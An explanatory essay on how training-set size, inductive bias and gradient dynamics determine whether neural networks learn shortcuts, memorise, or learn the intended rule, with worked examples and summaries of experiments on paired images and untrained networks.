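# How training-set size affects whether a neural network learns a shortcut, memorises or learns the intended rule

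## Several rules can fit the same training data

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. An automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the correct answers supplied with the examples. More than one rule usually fits those examples. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. A rule about humps and muzzles fits the photographs, and a rule about the colour of the ground fits almost as well. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two the network learns and whether a larger collection would change the outcome.

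*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes recognition software that labelled cows correctly on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many more cases. One network labelled a green, hilly landscape without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

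### How training works

A picture enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results in successive layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, to produce a score for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, say 0.9 for cow and 0.1 for camel. Training changes only the weights, and there are often many millions of them. Each setting of the weights gives one fixed function from pictures to probabilities, so choosing weights means choosing a function.

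The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's answers are. Most work on classification uses cross-entropy, which for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes increase it the most. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how steeply a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step usually uses only a small random batch of examples, so the method is commonly called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

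Designers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, write the quantity that training then minimises as, in slightly condensed notation,

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy on example i, w is the list of all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can arrive at different functions.

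If two rules give the same answers on every training photograph, the average loss on those photographs cannot separate them. Something else has to, and researchers call it inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to four sources:

- The architecture, meaning how the layers connect. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over an image, make it hard for a network to use an object's position.
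- The training data, which may or may not offer a shortcut.
- The loss. Cross-entropy gives a network little reason to go on learning once a simple predictor works.
- The optimisation method. SGD tends towards simple functions. Large steps favour patterns that many examples share, and small steps make complex patterns and memorisation easier.

Most definitions of inductive bias exclude the data, since the term is meant to cover what the learner adds to the data. Including the data is useful in practice because designers can change a collection of photographs much as they can change an architecture. A larger collection may also affect optimisation, because training uses each example fewer times if the number of steps stays fixed.

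*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes simplicity bias as the tendency of learning algorithms such as SGD to find solutions that encode simple functions. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means in this definition.

### Shortcuts, intended rules and memorisation

The intended rule is the one the designers want, and it stays correct when circumstances differ from those in the training data. For telling cows from camels, the intended rule uses the animal itself. A shortcut does well on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. For example, a rule that uses the ground fails when a cow is on a beach. The ground is called a spurious feature, and the animal's shape is a core feature. A network can also memorise its training set, identifying each photograph by details peculiar to it, without learning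 a rule that works on new photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, a toy case in which the candidate rules are easy to list. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once position no longer matched the label.

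A test on new pictures with the same layout is in-distribution, meaning that its data are drawn in the same way as the training data. Such a test cannot show whether the network uses position or shape, however many pictures it contains. An out-of-distribution test uses data on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and here it revealed the shortcut immediately.

Two properties of a feature affect which rule a network learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the fraction of examples on which the feature gives the right label. If f(x) is positive for cow and negative for camel, and y is the true label written as +1 or −1, the predictivity of f is the probability that y = sign f(x). Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature. Hermann and colleagues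 made artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often but had a larger numerical scale, which made it more available. When the difference in scale was big enough, networks relied mainly on the shortcut despite its lower predictivity.

In natural data, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose with this correlation. To learn which of the two drives a result, experimenters therefore have to build data in which they set each one separately.

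### What "more data" can mean

A training set of cow and camel photographs can grow in several ways. It can gain more examples of the same kind, such as another ten thousand photographs from the same pastures and deserts. It can gain diversity, the number of distinct kinds of example, through new breeds, weather and camera angles. It can also gain counterexamples, which are examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as cows on sand.

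A training set's size, variety and share of counterexamples need not change together. Adding random examples from the same source increases the number of counterexamples but not their share. Adding twenty new breeds of cow provides no counterexamples if every cow is standing on grass. Adding fifty cows on beaches to a set of ten thousand images does provide counterexamples, but it barely changes the set's size.

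The claim that more data cures shortcuts is too vague to test until someone specifies how the dataset grows. Geirhos and colleagues think that merely enlarging a dataset, even by orders of magnitude, rarely removes shortcut opportunities. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a comparison that supports this view. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs. On a standard test that places birds against matching and conflicting backgrounds, it was right on 88.3% of water birds over water and 70.1% over land, and on 99.1% of land birds over land and 90.5% over water. CLIPpy, a related model trained on only 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background. The two models also differ in design, so I would not read this as evidence that more examples do harm, only that 400 million were not enough to remove the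 shortcut.

### How many counterexamples a random sample contains

Suppose the colour of the ground gives the right answer for 95% of the photographs a designer might collect, and the designer draws n of them independently at random. The probability that the training set contains no counterexample to this shortcut is 0.95ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about 36%. Without a counterexample, the ground and the animal predict the label equally well, so the data contain no information about which one the designer intended. For n = 100 the probability falls to about 0.6%, and the training set contains five counterexamples on average.

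The number of photographs needed depends heavily on how often the shortcut is right. If it is right 95% of the time, a designer needs 59 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample. If it is right 99.5% of the time, the designer needs 598 for the same chance, and a sample of 100 contains no counterexample about 61% of the time. If the shortcut is always right, no number of random examples will include a counterexample.

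This is only a partial answer, because a counterexample only raises the loss of a network that follows the shortcut. Suppose that five of 100 training photographs are counterexamples, and that a network's output depends only on the ground. The network minimises its loss by giving 95% probability to the label that usually goes with the ground, for an average cross-entropy of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20. Random guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69, so the shortcut alone removes about 70% of the loss. Training may stop there, with the five counterexamples still misclassified, because time runs out or because a closer fit would increase the weight-decay penalty by more than it reduced the loss. If training continues, the network can reduce the remaining 0.20 by using the animal instead of the ground, or by keeping the rule about the ground and memorising the five exceptions.

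Bayat and colleagues analysed a case of the last kind. Each of their artificial inputs has a core feature, a spurious feature and a block of random noise that is different for every example. In their illustration, the spurious feature agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples, and they multiply it by five so that the network learns it faster. Without the noise block, the network first fits the majority through the spurious feature, then shifts to the core feature to fit the remaining 10%. It then does well on new examples whether or not the spurious feature agrees with the label. With the noise block, the network instead memorises the exceptions by their noise. The training loss falls to zero, which leaves no error to move the network towards the core feature, and it fails on new examples in which the correlation is reversed.

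They also prove a version of this for a linear model, in the limit of many examples and vanishing weight decay. With or without noise, the model classifies the whole training set correctly. Without noise, its answers on new inputs match the true label with probability tending to 1, but with noise in enough dimensions and a spurious feature on a large enough scale, they match the spurious feature with probability tending to 1. The theorem does not establish how often real photographs meet these conditions. There is some evidence that the mechanism also occurs in trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that are critical for memorising the examples that break the correlation.

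### Is the learned function accurate, simple and stable?

Three questions apply to every experiment on this subject, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

A network that memorises can score perfectly on its training set and still fail on new examples from the same distribution. A network that uses a shortcut passes on those examples but fails out of distribution, so accuracy has to be measured on both kinds of test. A drop in out-of-distribution accuracy identifies the shortcut only if the test changes the spurious feature and keeps the rest of the picture the same. The CounterAnimal collection, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, has photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual habitat and some against unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do significantly worse on the unusual ones, which suggests that they rely on the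 background. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined one CLIP model's errors on this collection and found that most were confusions between closely similar categories, which can have other causes.

Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity, and *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several rival definitions. The table applies the main measures to parity, a standard awkward case. The input is a string of 30 bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in ten particular positions is odd or even.

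| Measure | A function is simple if | Parity of 10 bits out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | a short program computes it | Simple: about 25 bits name the ten positions, and the rest of the program is short |
| Linear pieces | few flat pieces make up the boundary between its answers | Complex: ten parallel cuts, where a single threshold needs one |
| Frequency | its output changes slowly as the input changes | Complex: flipping any one of the ten bits reverses the answer |
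| Weight norm | a network with small weights can compute it | Depends on the architecture |
| Samples needed to learn | a learner finds it from few examples | Depends on the learner: a few dozen suffice for one that solves equations, while one that uses only averages over examples has a very hard task |

Other papers make the same point about parity. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, note that a very short rule can depend on all its inputs jointly, so that no sum of smaller parts reproduces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a parity is easy to describe once the relevant positions are known, but very sensitive to noise when there are many such positions.

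Parity is an artificial function, and Paren expects the measures to agree fairly well outside such constructions. I am less sure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained an ordinary image classifier under 27 settings. For each network they measured the gap between training and test accuracy, the size of the weights, and an "effective degree", which is roughly how curved the network's output is along a straight line between two inputs. Networks with a higher effective degree had larger gaps, as one would expect if simple functions generalise better. However, networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps.

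One theoretical result suggests that two measures of simplicity, weight size and program length, agree. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for an idealised kind of network, the smallest weight norm that can produce a given string matches the length of the shortest program for it, up to a logarithmic factor. Gradient descent may stop at much larger weights, so the theorem and the measurements of Zhang and colleagues can both be right. *Neural Redshift* (2024), which uses several measures that rank functions in the same order, warns that even these have no comparable units. Anyone claiming that a network learned "the simpler rule" therefore has to name the measure.

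Stability has three senses, and an experiment that establishes one may leave the others open.

A network's learned function can stay the same as gradient descent continues and still depend on how the weights were initialised. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by SGD with small steps and varied only the scale of the random initial weights. Training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes over the data left this gap almost unchanged. The gap vanished with a well-tuned recipe that included larger steps and weight decay, so the dependence came from the training procedure as a whole.

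Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules when only the random seed changes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In distribution, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On an out-of-distribution test that swapped subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar divergence in practical systems across many fields, mostly from changes of seed alone. Underspecification means that the data and the training procedure allow several functions that score alike in distribution but differ outside it. Larger training sets can reduce this variation.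 In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), ten models that learned from the same labelled data agreed with one another more often as the dataset grew. This agreement doesn't prove that they learned the intended rule, because all ten could have learned the same shortcut.

The remaining sense is stability across fresh samples of training data, which the counting example can illustrate. If two teams each draw 20 photographs from the source in which the ground indicates the correct label 95% of the time, there is about a 46% chance that one team gets at least one counterexample and the other gets none. The two teams may then train networks that follow different rules, though neither made a mistake. With 100 photographs each, the chance of such a split is about 1%.

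## Paired images: which of two perfect predictors a network uses

When a shortcut is always right, no random sample contains a counterexample, so inductive bias alone determines whether a network learns the shortcut or the intended rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built images to test which of the two a network learns in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020).

Each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small colour photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to give the label. If the designer wants the network to tell cars from trucks, the digit is a shortcut that always works in training. The training set has 50,000 pairs and the test set has 10,000. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with only 6,000 pictures of each kind of object, so the pairs reuse photographs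 in new combinations.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on these pairs. All four classified ordinary test pairs almost perfectly, which they could have done using either half. To find out which half each network used, the researchers replaced the digit in each test pair with one from another randomly chosen pair and kept the photograph and label, so the digit no longer carried any information about the label. A network's accuracy would then fall to chance if it used only the digit, but not if it could use the photograph. They then repeated the test, replacing the photograph instead of the digit.

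The results are measured by AUC, which is 1.0 when a network ranks every example of one class above every example of the other, and about 0.5 when its ranking is random. Randomising the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, depending on the network. Randomising the photographs left it at 1.00 and barely changed the distribution of the networks' raw scores, so the photographs had almost no effect on how confident the networks were. Other pairings, such as the digits 1 and 4 or photographs of aeroplanes and ships, gave the same result.

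GoogLeNet could learn from the photographs alone, reaching 95.4% accuracy. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues repeated the test and reported about 48% accuracy with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs.

### Is the digit simpler, or only easier to see?

Shah and colleagues use the linear-pieces measure of simplicity for each feature separately, but they did not count the pieces for the digits or the photographs. The digits also differ from the photographs in other ways, such as having high contrast and a plain background, so the paired images do not separate the effect of simplicity from that of availability.

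Their artificial data control this better. Each input is a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a rule that uses it needs four thresholds. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the one-threshold feature and ignored the banded ones, even when there were 249 banded features. When the experimenters removed the one-threshold feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the banded features. Networks still preferred the one-threshold feature in a variant where it was right only 95% of the time and the banded features were always right.

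In the same experiments, networks with different random seeds came to rely on different features when all the features had five bands. When one feature was simpler than the rest, the networks relied on that feature whatever the seed.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found a similar ordering with other cues. They trained networks on images of simple shapes in which properties such as colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which these properties pointed to different labels. All three architectures, including a vision transformer, followed colour nearly 100% of the time. Two did no better than chance on the other properties, while the third, a 20-layer residual network, did somewhat better than chance on scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, no single property dominated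 to the same degree, but the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age. The extreme result of 2020 therefore does not always occur, even when every cue is perfect.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer between input and output.

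### Remedies that failed

Shah and colleagues tried many changes to training, most of them only on the banded data. The ReLU listed in the table is the usual nonlinear step between layers, and it replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Change to training | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network | Paired images, banded data | Better resistance to small alterations, but still no use of the complex features |
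| Combining 3, 5 or 10 networks | Banded data with a noisy simple feature | No gain, because all the networks made the same mistakes |
| Weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random units | Banded data | No effect |
| Two other optimisers and three alternatives to ReLU | Banded data | No effect |
| Initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size | Banded data | No effect |
| Starting from a network trained on banded features alone | Banded data | Partial success: the network kept some use of them but also picked up the simple feature |

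In the paired-image experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* concludes that the networks still ignored the photographs. The supporting table lists accuracies near 50% under the heading of randomised photographs, which would mean that the networks relied on the photographs. The heading should probably refer to randomised digits, because the ordinarily trained networks also score about 50% in that column, and every other test shows that those networks ignore the photographs.

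Zhang and colleagues also had little success when they penalised "effective degree", their measure of how curved a network's output is. The accuracies under randomisation barely changed. A penalty on complexity is unlikely to help when the shortcut is the simpler rule.

### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights shows how gradient descent can favour one perfect predictor over another. Let each input be x = (3y, 1y), where y is the label, +1 or −1. Both numbers reveal the label, but the first is three times as large. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

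f(x) = w₁·3y + w₂·1y = y(3w₁ + w₂)

With the square loss ½(y − f(x))², the loss on every example is ½r², where r = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂ is the error that remains. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights as follows:

w₁ → w₁ + 3ηr
w₂ → w₂ + ηr

If both weights start at zero, each step adds three times as much to w₁ as to w₂, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. With η = 0.01, the first step gives weights of 0.03 and 0.01 and reduces r from 1 to 0.9. Each later step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the weights approach 0.3 and 0.1. The first feature then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the second supplies 0.1. The split is nine to one because the larger feature gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger number. For features of sizes a and b, the first supplies a²/(a² + b²) of the output.

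Many other weights fit the data equally well. For example, the weights (0, 1) ignore the first feature and have zero loss. Gradient descent would stay there if it started there, because r would already be zero. This may be why starting from a network trained on the complex features was the one remedy in the table that partly worked.

When the two features disagree, the sign of the trained model's output matches the first. For x = (−3, 1) with the label +1, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, which is wrong. For x = (3, −1) with the same label, the output is 0.8, which is right. A randomisation test would therefore find 50% accuracy with the first feature randomised and 100% with the second, the same pattern as for the digits and photographs. The second feature does supply a tenth of the output, but this is visible only in the raw scores, where flipping that feature lowers the output from 1 to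 0.8. In the paired images the raw scores hardly changed, so those networks relied on the digit by more than nine to one.

Adding a layer can make the split this lopsided. Suppose each feature passes through two separate weights, so that the output is y(3u₁v₁ + u₂v₂). The gradient for u₁ is proportional to v₁ and the gradient for v₁ is proportional to u₁, so the product u₁v₁ grows in proportion to its current size. The stronger feature's product grows at three times the rate of the weaker one's. If both products start at 0.001 and the steps are small, the weaker feature supplies about 0.7% of the final output, compared with 10% without the extra layer.

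### Faster directions and fading gradients

Image classifiers are not linear in their inputs, but a very wide network is nearly linear in its weights, because each weight needs to move only a little during training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a tool for studying this case. For two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step that raises the network's output on one also raises it on the other. The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a square matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set that gradient descent fits independently of one another, and each eigenvalue sets the speed. For the square loss, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* gives the error that remains along eigenvector i after time t as

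(initial error along i) × exp(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If two features of sizes 3 and 1 varied independently, their eigenvalues would be in the ratio 9 to 1. By the time training had reduced the error along the first to 1% of its starting value, about 60% of the error along the second would remain. Training that stopped then would leave a network that relied mostly on the first feature.

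When the two features are perfectly correlated, as in the x = (3y, 1y) data, the kernel matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the pattern of labels. Fitting that pattern produces the nine-to-one mixture. Longer training does not help the network learn the second feature separately, because there is no slower pattern left to learn it from. The kernel account is exact only for networks so wide that the kernel stays fixed, and the kernels of practical networks change as they train.

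Cross-entropy also favours the predictor that the network learns first. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. As the network learns to recognise the digits, p rises from about 0.5 to 0.99 and the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so each example changes the weights one fiftieth as much. A detector for cars and trucks takes longer to form because several layers have to work together, and by then little gradient is left to train it.

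*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking groups of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. They also proved, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

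Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation can be useful when new data share the dominant feature, because ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting. The digit rule is in fact the more accurate of the two rules on ordinary test pairs.

### Do linear models have the bias too?

The worked example seems to conflict with a result of Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models trained on 3,200 of their artificial examples were nearly unbiased. They measured bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. One network they plotted had a bias of 0.53.

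Both results can hold because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that sometimes disagreed, and the features' errors determined the best weight for each. A linear model can reach that weighting whatever the scale of the features. If a feature is three times as large, the model can give it a weight one third the size. In the x = (3y, 1y) data the features never disagree, so infinitely many weightings fit, and scale determines which one gradient descent reaches.

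Hermann and colleagues support the measurements with theorems about two-layer networks in the kernel limit. For a linear network, the sensitivity to each feature is the same however large the features are. Using some approximations, they prove that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive features. They also tested a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied too much on the larger object even when that object's colour predicted the label less reliably. Size in the image can thus make a feature more available even if it is no simpler than the other feature.

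Another explanation of shortcuts depends on the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights of a linear model that separates its training data keep growing, and the boundary drifts towards the position with the largest margin. Some researchers have treated this drift as the main cause of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tests the idea by penalising large network outputs, which stops them from growing. As the penalty becomes very strong, the boundary of a linear network approaches the one that the square loss would give, which still leans towards the shortcut. Small ReLU networks trained to separate four clusters of points behaved the same way.

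Margin maximisation is therefore not the only cause. In this analysis the shortcut holds for most examples but not all, and its influence depends on how many examples follow it and how widely the examples are scattered. When the scatter within each cluster is very small, the proportion of examples that follow the shortcut no longer affects the boundary.

### Changing which half the network uses

Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed the same penalty on outputs as a remedy, called spectral decoupling. It keeps the network from becoming very confident, so the gradients do not fade as much. On celebrity portraits, where gender predicts hair colour well but not perfectly, a version with four tuned settings raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%. It would not help a linear model on the x = (3y, 1y) data, because the penalty depends only on the output, so every step would still change the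 two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Yunis (2026) likewise notes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the method needs data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

Yunis found a way to make networks use the photographs in the paired images. The method trains a small four-layer network repeatedly on the same pairs:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
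2. Find the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, using a standard decomposition that ranks directions by how much the matrix amplifies them.
3. Start again with new weights, and remove those directions from every update.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to the blocked list and repeat.

The test swapped the halves between classes, so that a 0 appeared with a truck. After the first round, swapping the digits gave nearly 100% error and swapping the photographs had no effect, which matches the 2020 result. In later rounds, swapping the photographs gave errors above 70%, and swapping the digits caused much less error. Pictures of the first layer show that its strongest directions begin as digit detectors, then respond to finer and finer curves in the digits, and then respond to the photographs once most of the usable signal in the digits is blocked.

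The change raised error on ordinary test pairs as the networks came to depend on the harder half. Simpler interventions did not lead the network to use the photographs. One of these was Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent directions. The blocking method brought no clear benefit in larger networks. When Yunis trained sets of image classifiers and tested what they had learned on a new collection, sets trained with blocking scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for those trained in the ordinary way.

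Changing the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, can also change which feature a network prefers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to design this function, representing it as a chain of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trains a fresh network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the segments to improve performance on held-out data. On ordinary image classification, the learned functions performed about as well as ReLU, and those that started from ReLU stayed close to it. On data with shortcuts, different learned functions led networks to use different image features. The three alternatives to ReLU that Shah and colleagues tried had made no difference, so changing the preference seems to require a function designed for the purpose. The outer loop can also use held-out data that differ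 from the training data. Such data can provide evidence about which feature the designer wants, which perfectly correlated examples lack.

These results qualify the 2020 finding but do not refute it. With ordinary training, networks still learn the digit, as they did in Yunis's first round and in the 2026 repetition by Zhang and colleagues. But networks can learn the photograph while the digit is present if someone changes the training procedure, which contradicts the stronger reading that they cannot. Blocking strong directions pushes the network away from whatever it learned first, whether or not that was the intended rule. If the designer had wanted a digit reader, the same method would have made the network worse.

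### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

In the x = (3y, 1y) data, every example produces the same update, whether its label is +1 or −1. The average update over ten examples therefore equals the average over ten million, and gradient descent reaches the weights 0.3 and 0.1 in both cases. Updates differ from one paired image to another, but a larger random sample only brings the average update closer to the average for the source, where the digit and the photograph always indicate the same label.

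Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Each input has d coordinates. A single threshold separates the classes on one coordinate, the classes form three alternating bands on another, and the rest are noise. For training sets from roughly d² examples up to a higher power of d, a short run of gradient descent gives the single-threshold coordinate a weight roughly √d times that of the banded one. Test error on data from the same source is close to zero.

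The experiments on paired images used only one training-set size, so they do not show how the result changes as the number of pairs grows. At that size, a shortage of data does not explain which predictor the network used, because the photographs alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy. With far fewer pairs, a network might be unable to learn to tell cars from trucks at all. More pairs would make that rule learnable, but the other image in each pair would still predict every label, so the network could fit the training set without using the rule.

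Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. A second book with the same arrows would add new positions, but the network could fit those without learning chess either. Pezeshki and colleagues stress that one book already contains the information needed to play chess, but training stops extracting information once the arrows suffice. Yunis's later rounds support this view, since those networks learned about the photographs from the original 50,000 pairs.

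Adding an example in which the two features disagree can change the outcome. If the two-number data also contain x = (−3, 1) with the label +1, only the weights (0, 1) fit every example, so a linear model trained for long enough will stop using the first feature. A larger network could instead memorise the exception.

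## Untrained networks: whether simple functions are favoured before any learning

Networks learn shortcuts partly because gradient descent fits some patterns faster than others, but the architecture may also contribute. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. If far more settings compute simple functions than complex ones, even a random search through the weights would usually find a simple one. Researchers can check this without training by drawing the weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes each time. The fraction of draws that give a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

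### Counting the functions of random networks

The method needs a network small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used a network that takes seven bits as input and outputs one bit. Each function is a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, enough to compute almost all of these functions.

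Some functions came up repeatedly in the experiment, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1% for the most common one. If this formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers a great deal. The size of the smallest logical formula for a function gave a similar ordering. The results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory,

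P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated description length of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The theory shows only that a bias would have this form if there is one, so the counting was needed to establish that it exists.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias affects learning. They needed networks whose bias they could change. The bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the scale of the random weights, so they used a network with ten layers of 40 units and tanh, an S-shaped activation function. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights at each of several scales from 1 to 8. At scale 1, the probability P(f) of drawing a function f was roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so the two factors cancel, and a random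 network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At scale 8, the simplest functions were still some 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that most random networks computed complex ones.

They then trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random does no better on the rest than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks that started at scale 1 made far fewer errors than those that started at scale 8. When the target was very complex, both groups did badly. The function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target at scale 1 and more complex than the target at scale 8.

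The weight scale also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the difference. Das and colleagues found that initial scale had a large effect, but the effect disappeared under a better training recipe. Stronger evidence comes from a calculation that uses only the prior and the data to predict what trained networks learn.

### Why the size of the training set matters

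The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a training sample S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S | f) is 1 if f gives the right label for every training example and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Any function that mislabels a training example therefore ends up with probability 0, while the others keep the relative probabilities they had before training.

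Suppose a shortcut has prior 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the intended rule has prior 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the sample contains no counterexample to the shortcut, both rules fit and the odds in favour of the shortcut are 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Adding a thousand examples that both rules get right doesn't change these odds. Adding one counterexample reduces the shortcut's probability to zero and, if these are the only two candidates, raises the intended rule's probability from about one in a billion to 1.

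With more candidates, one counterexample may not be enough. Another function follows the shortcut everywhere except on the counterexample. Picking out one of 128 inputs takes 7 bits, so a plausible prior for this patched shortcut is 2⁻¹⁷, which beats the intended rule by about eight million to one. If each further exception costs another 7 bits, the patched shortcut is still ahead after four counterexamples, with 2⁻³⁸ against 2⁻⁴⁰, and falls behind after five, with 2⁻⁴⁵. (Two-part description length, which the coloured-digit experiments use, makes this trade-off exact.)

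Ordinary examples also remove candidates, such as functions that have memorised the sample. If such a function is right only half the time on other inputs, it has about a one in a thousand chance of fitting ten new examples. More data of the same kind can therefore rule out memorisation without ruling out a perfect shortcut.

A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the measured prior to predict how complex the functions found by trained networks would be. The predictions captured the main trends for three targets and several training-set sizes. As m grew, the complexity of the networks' functions became concentrated near that of the target.

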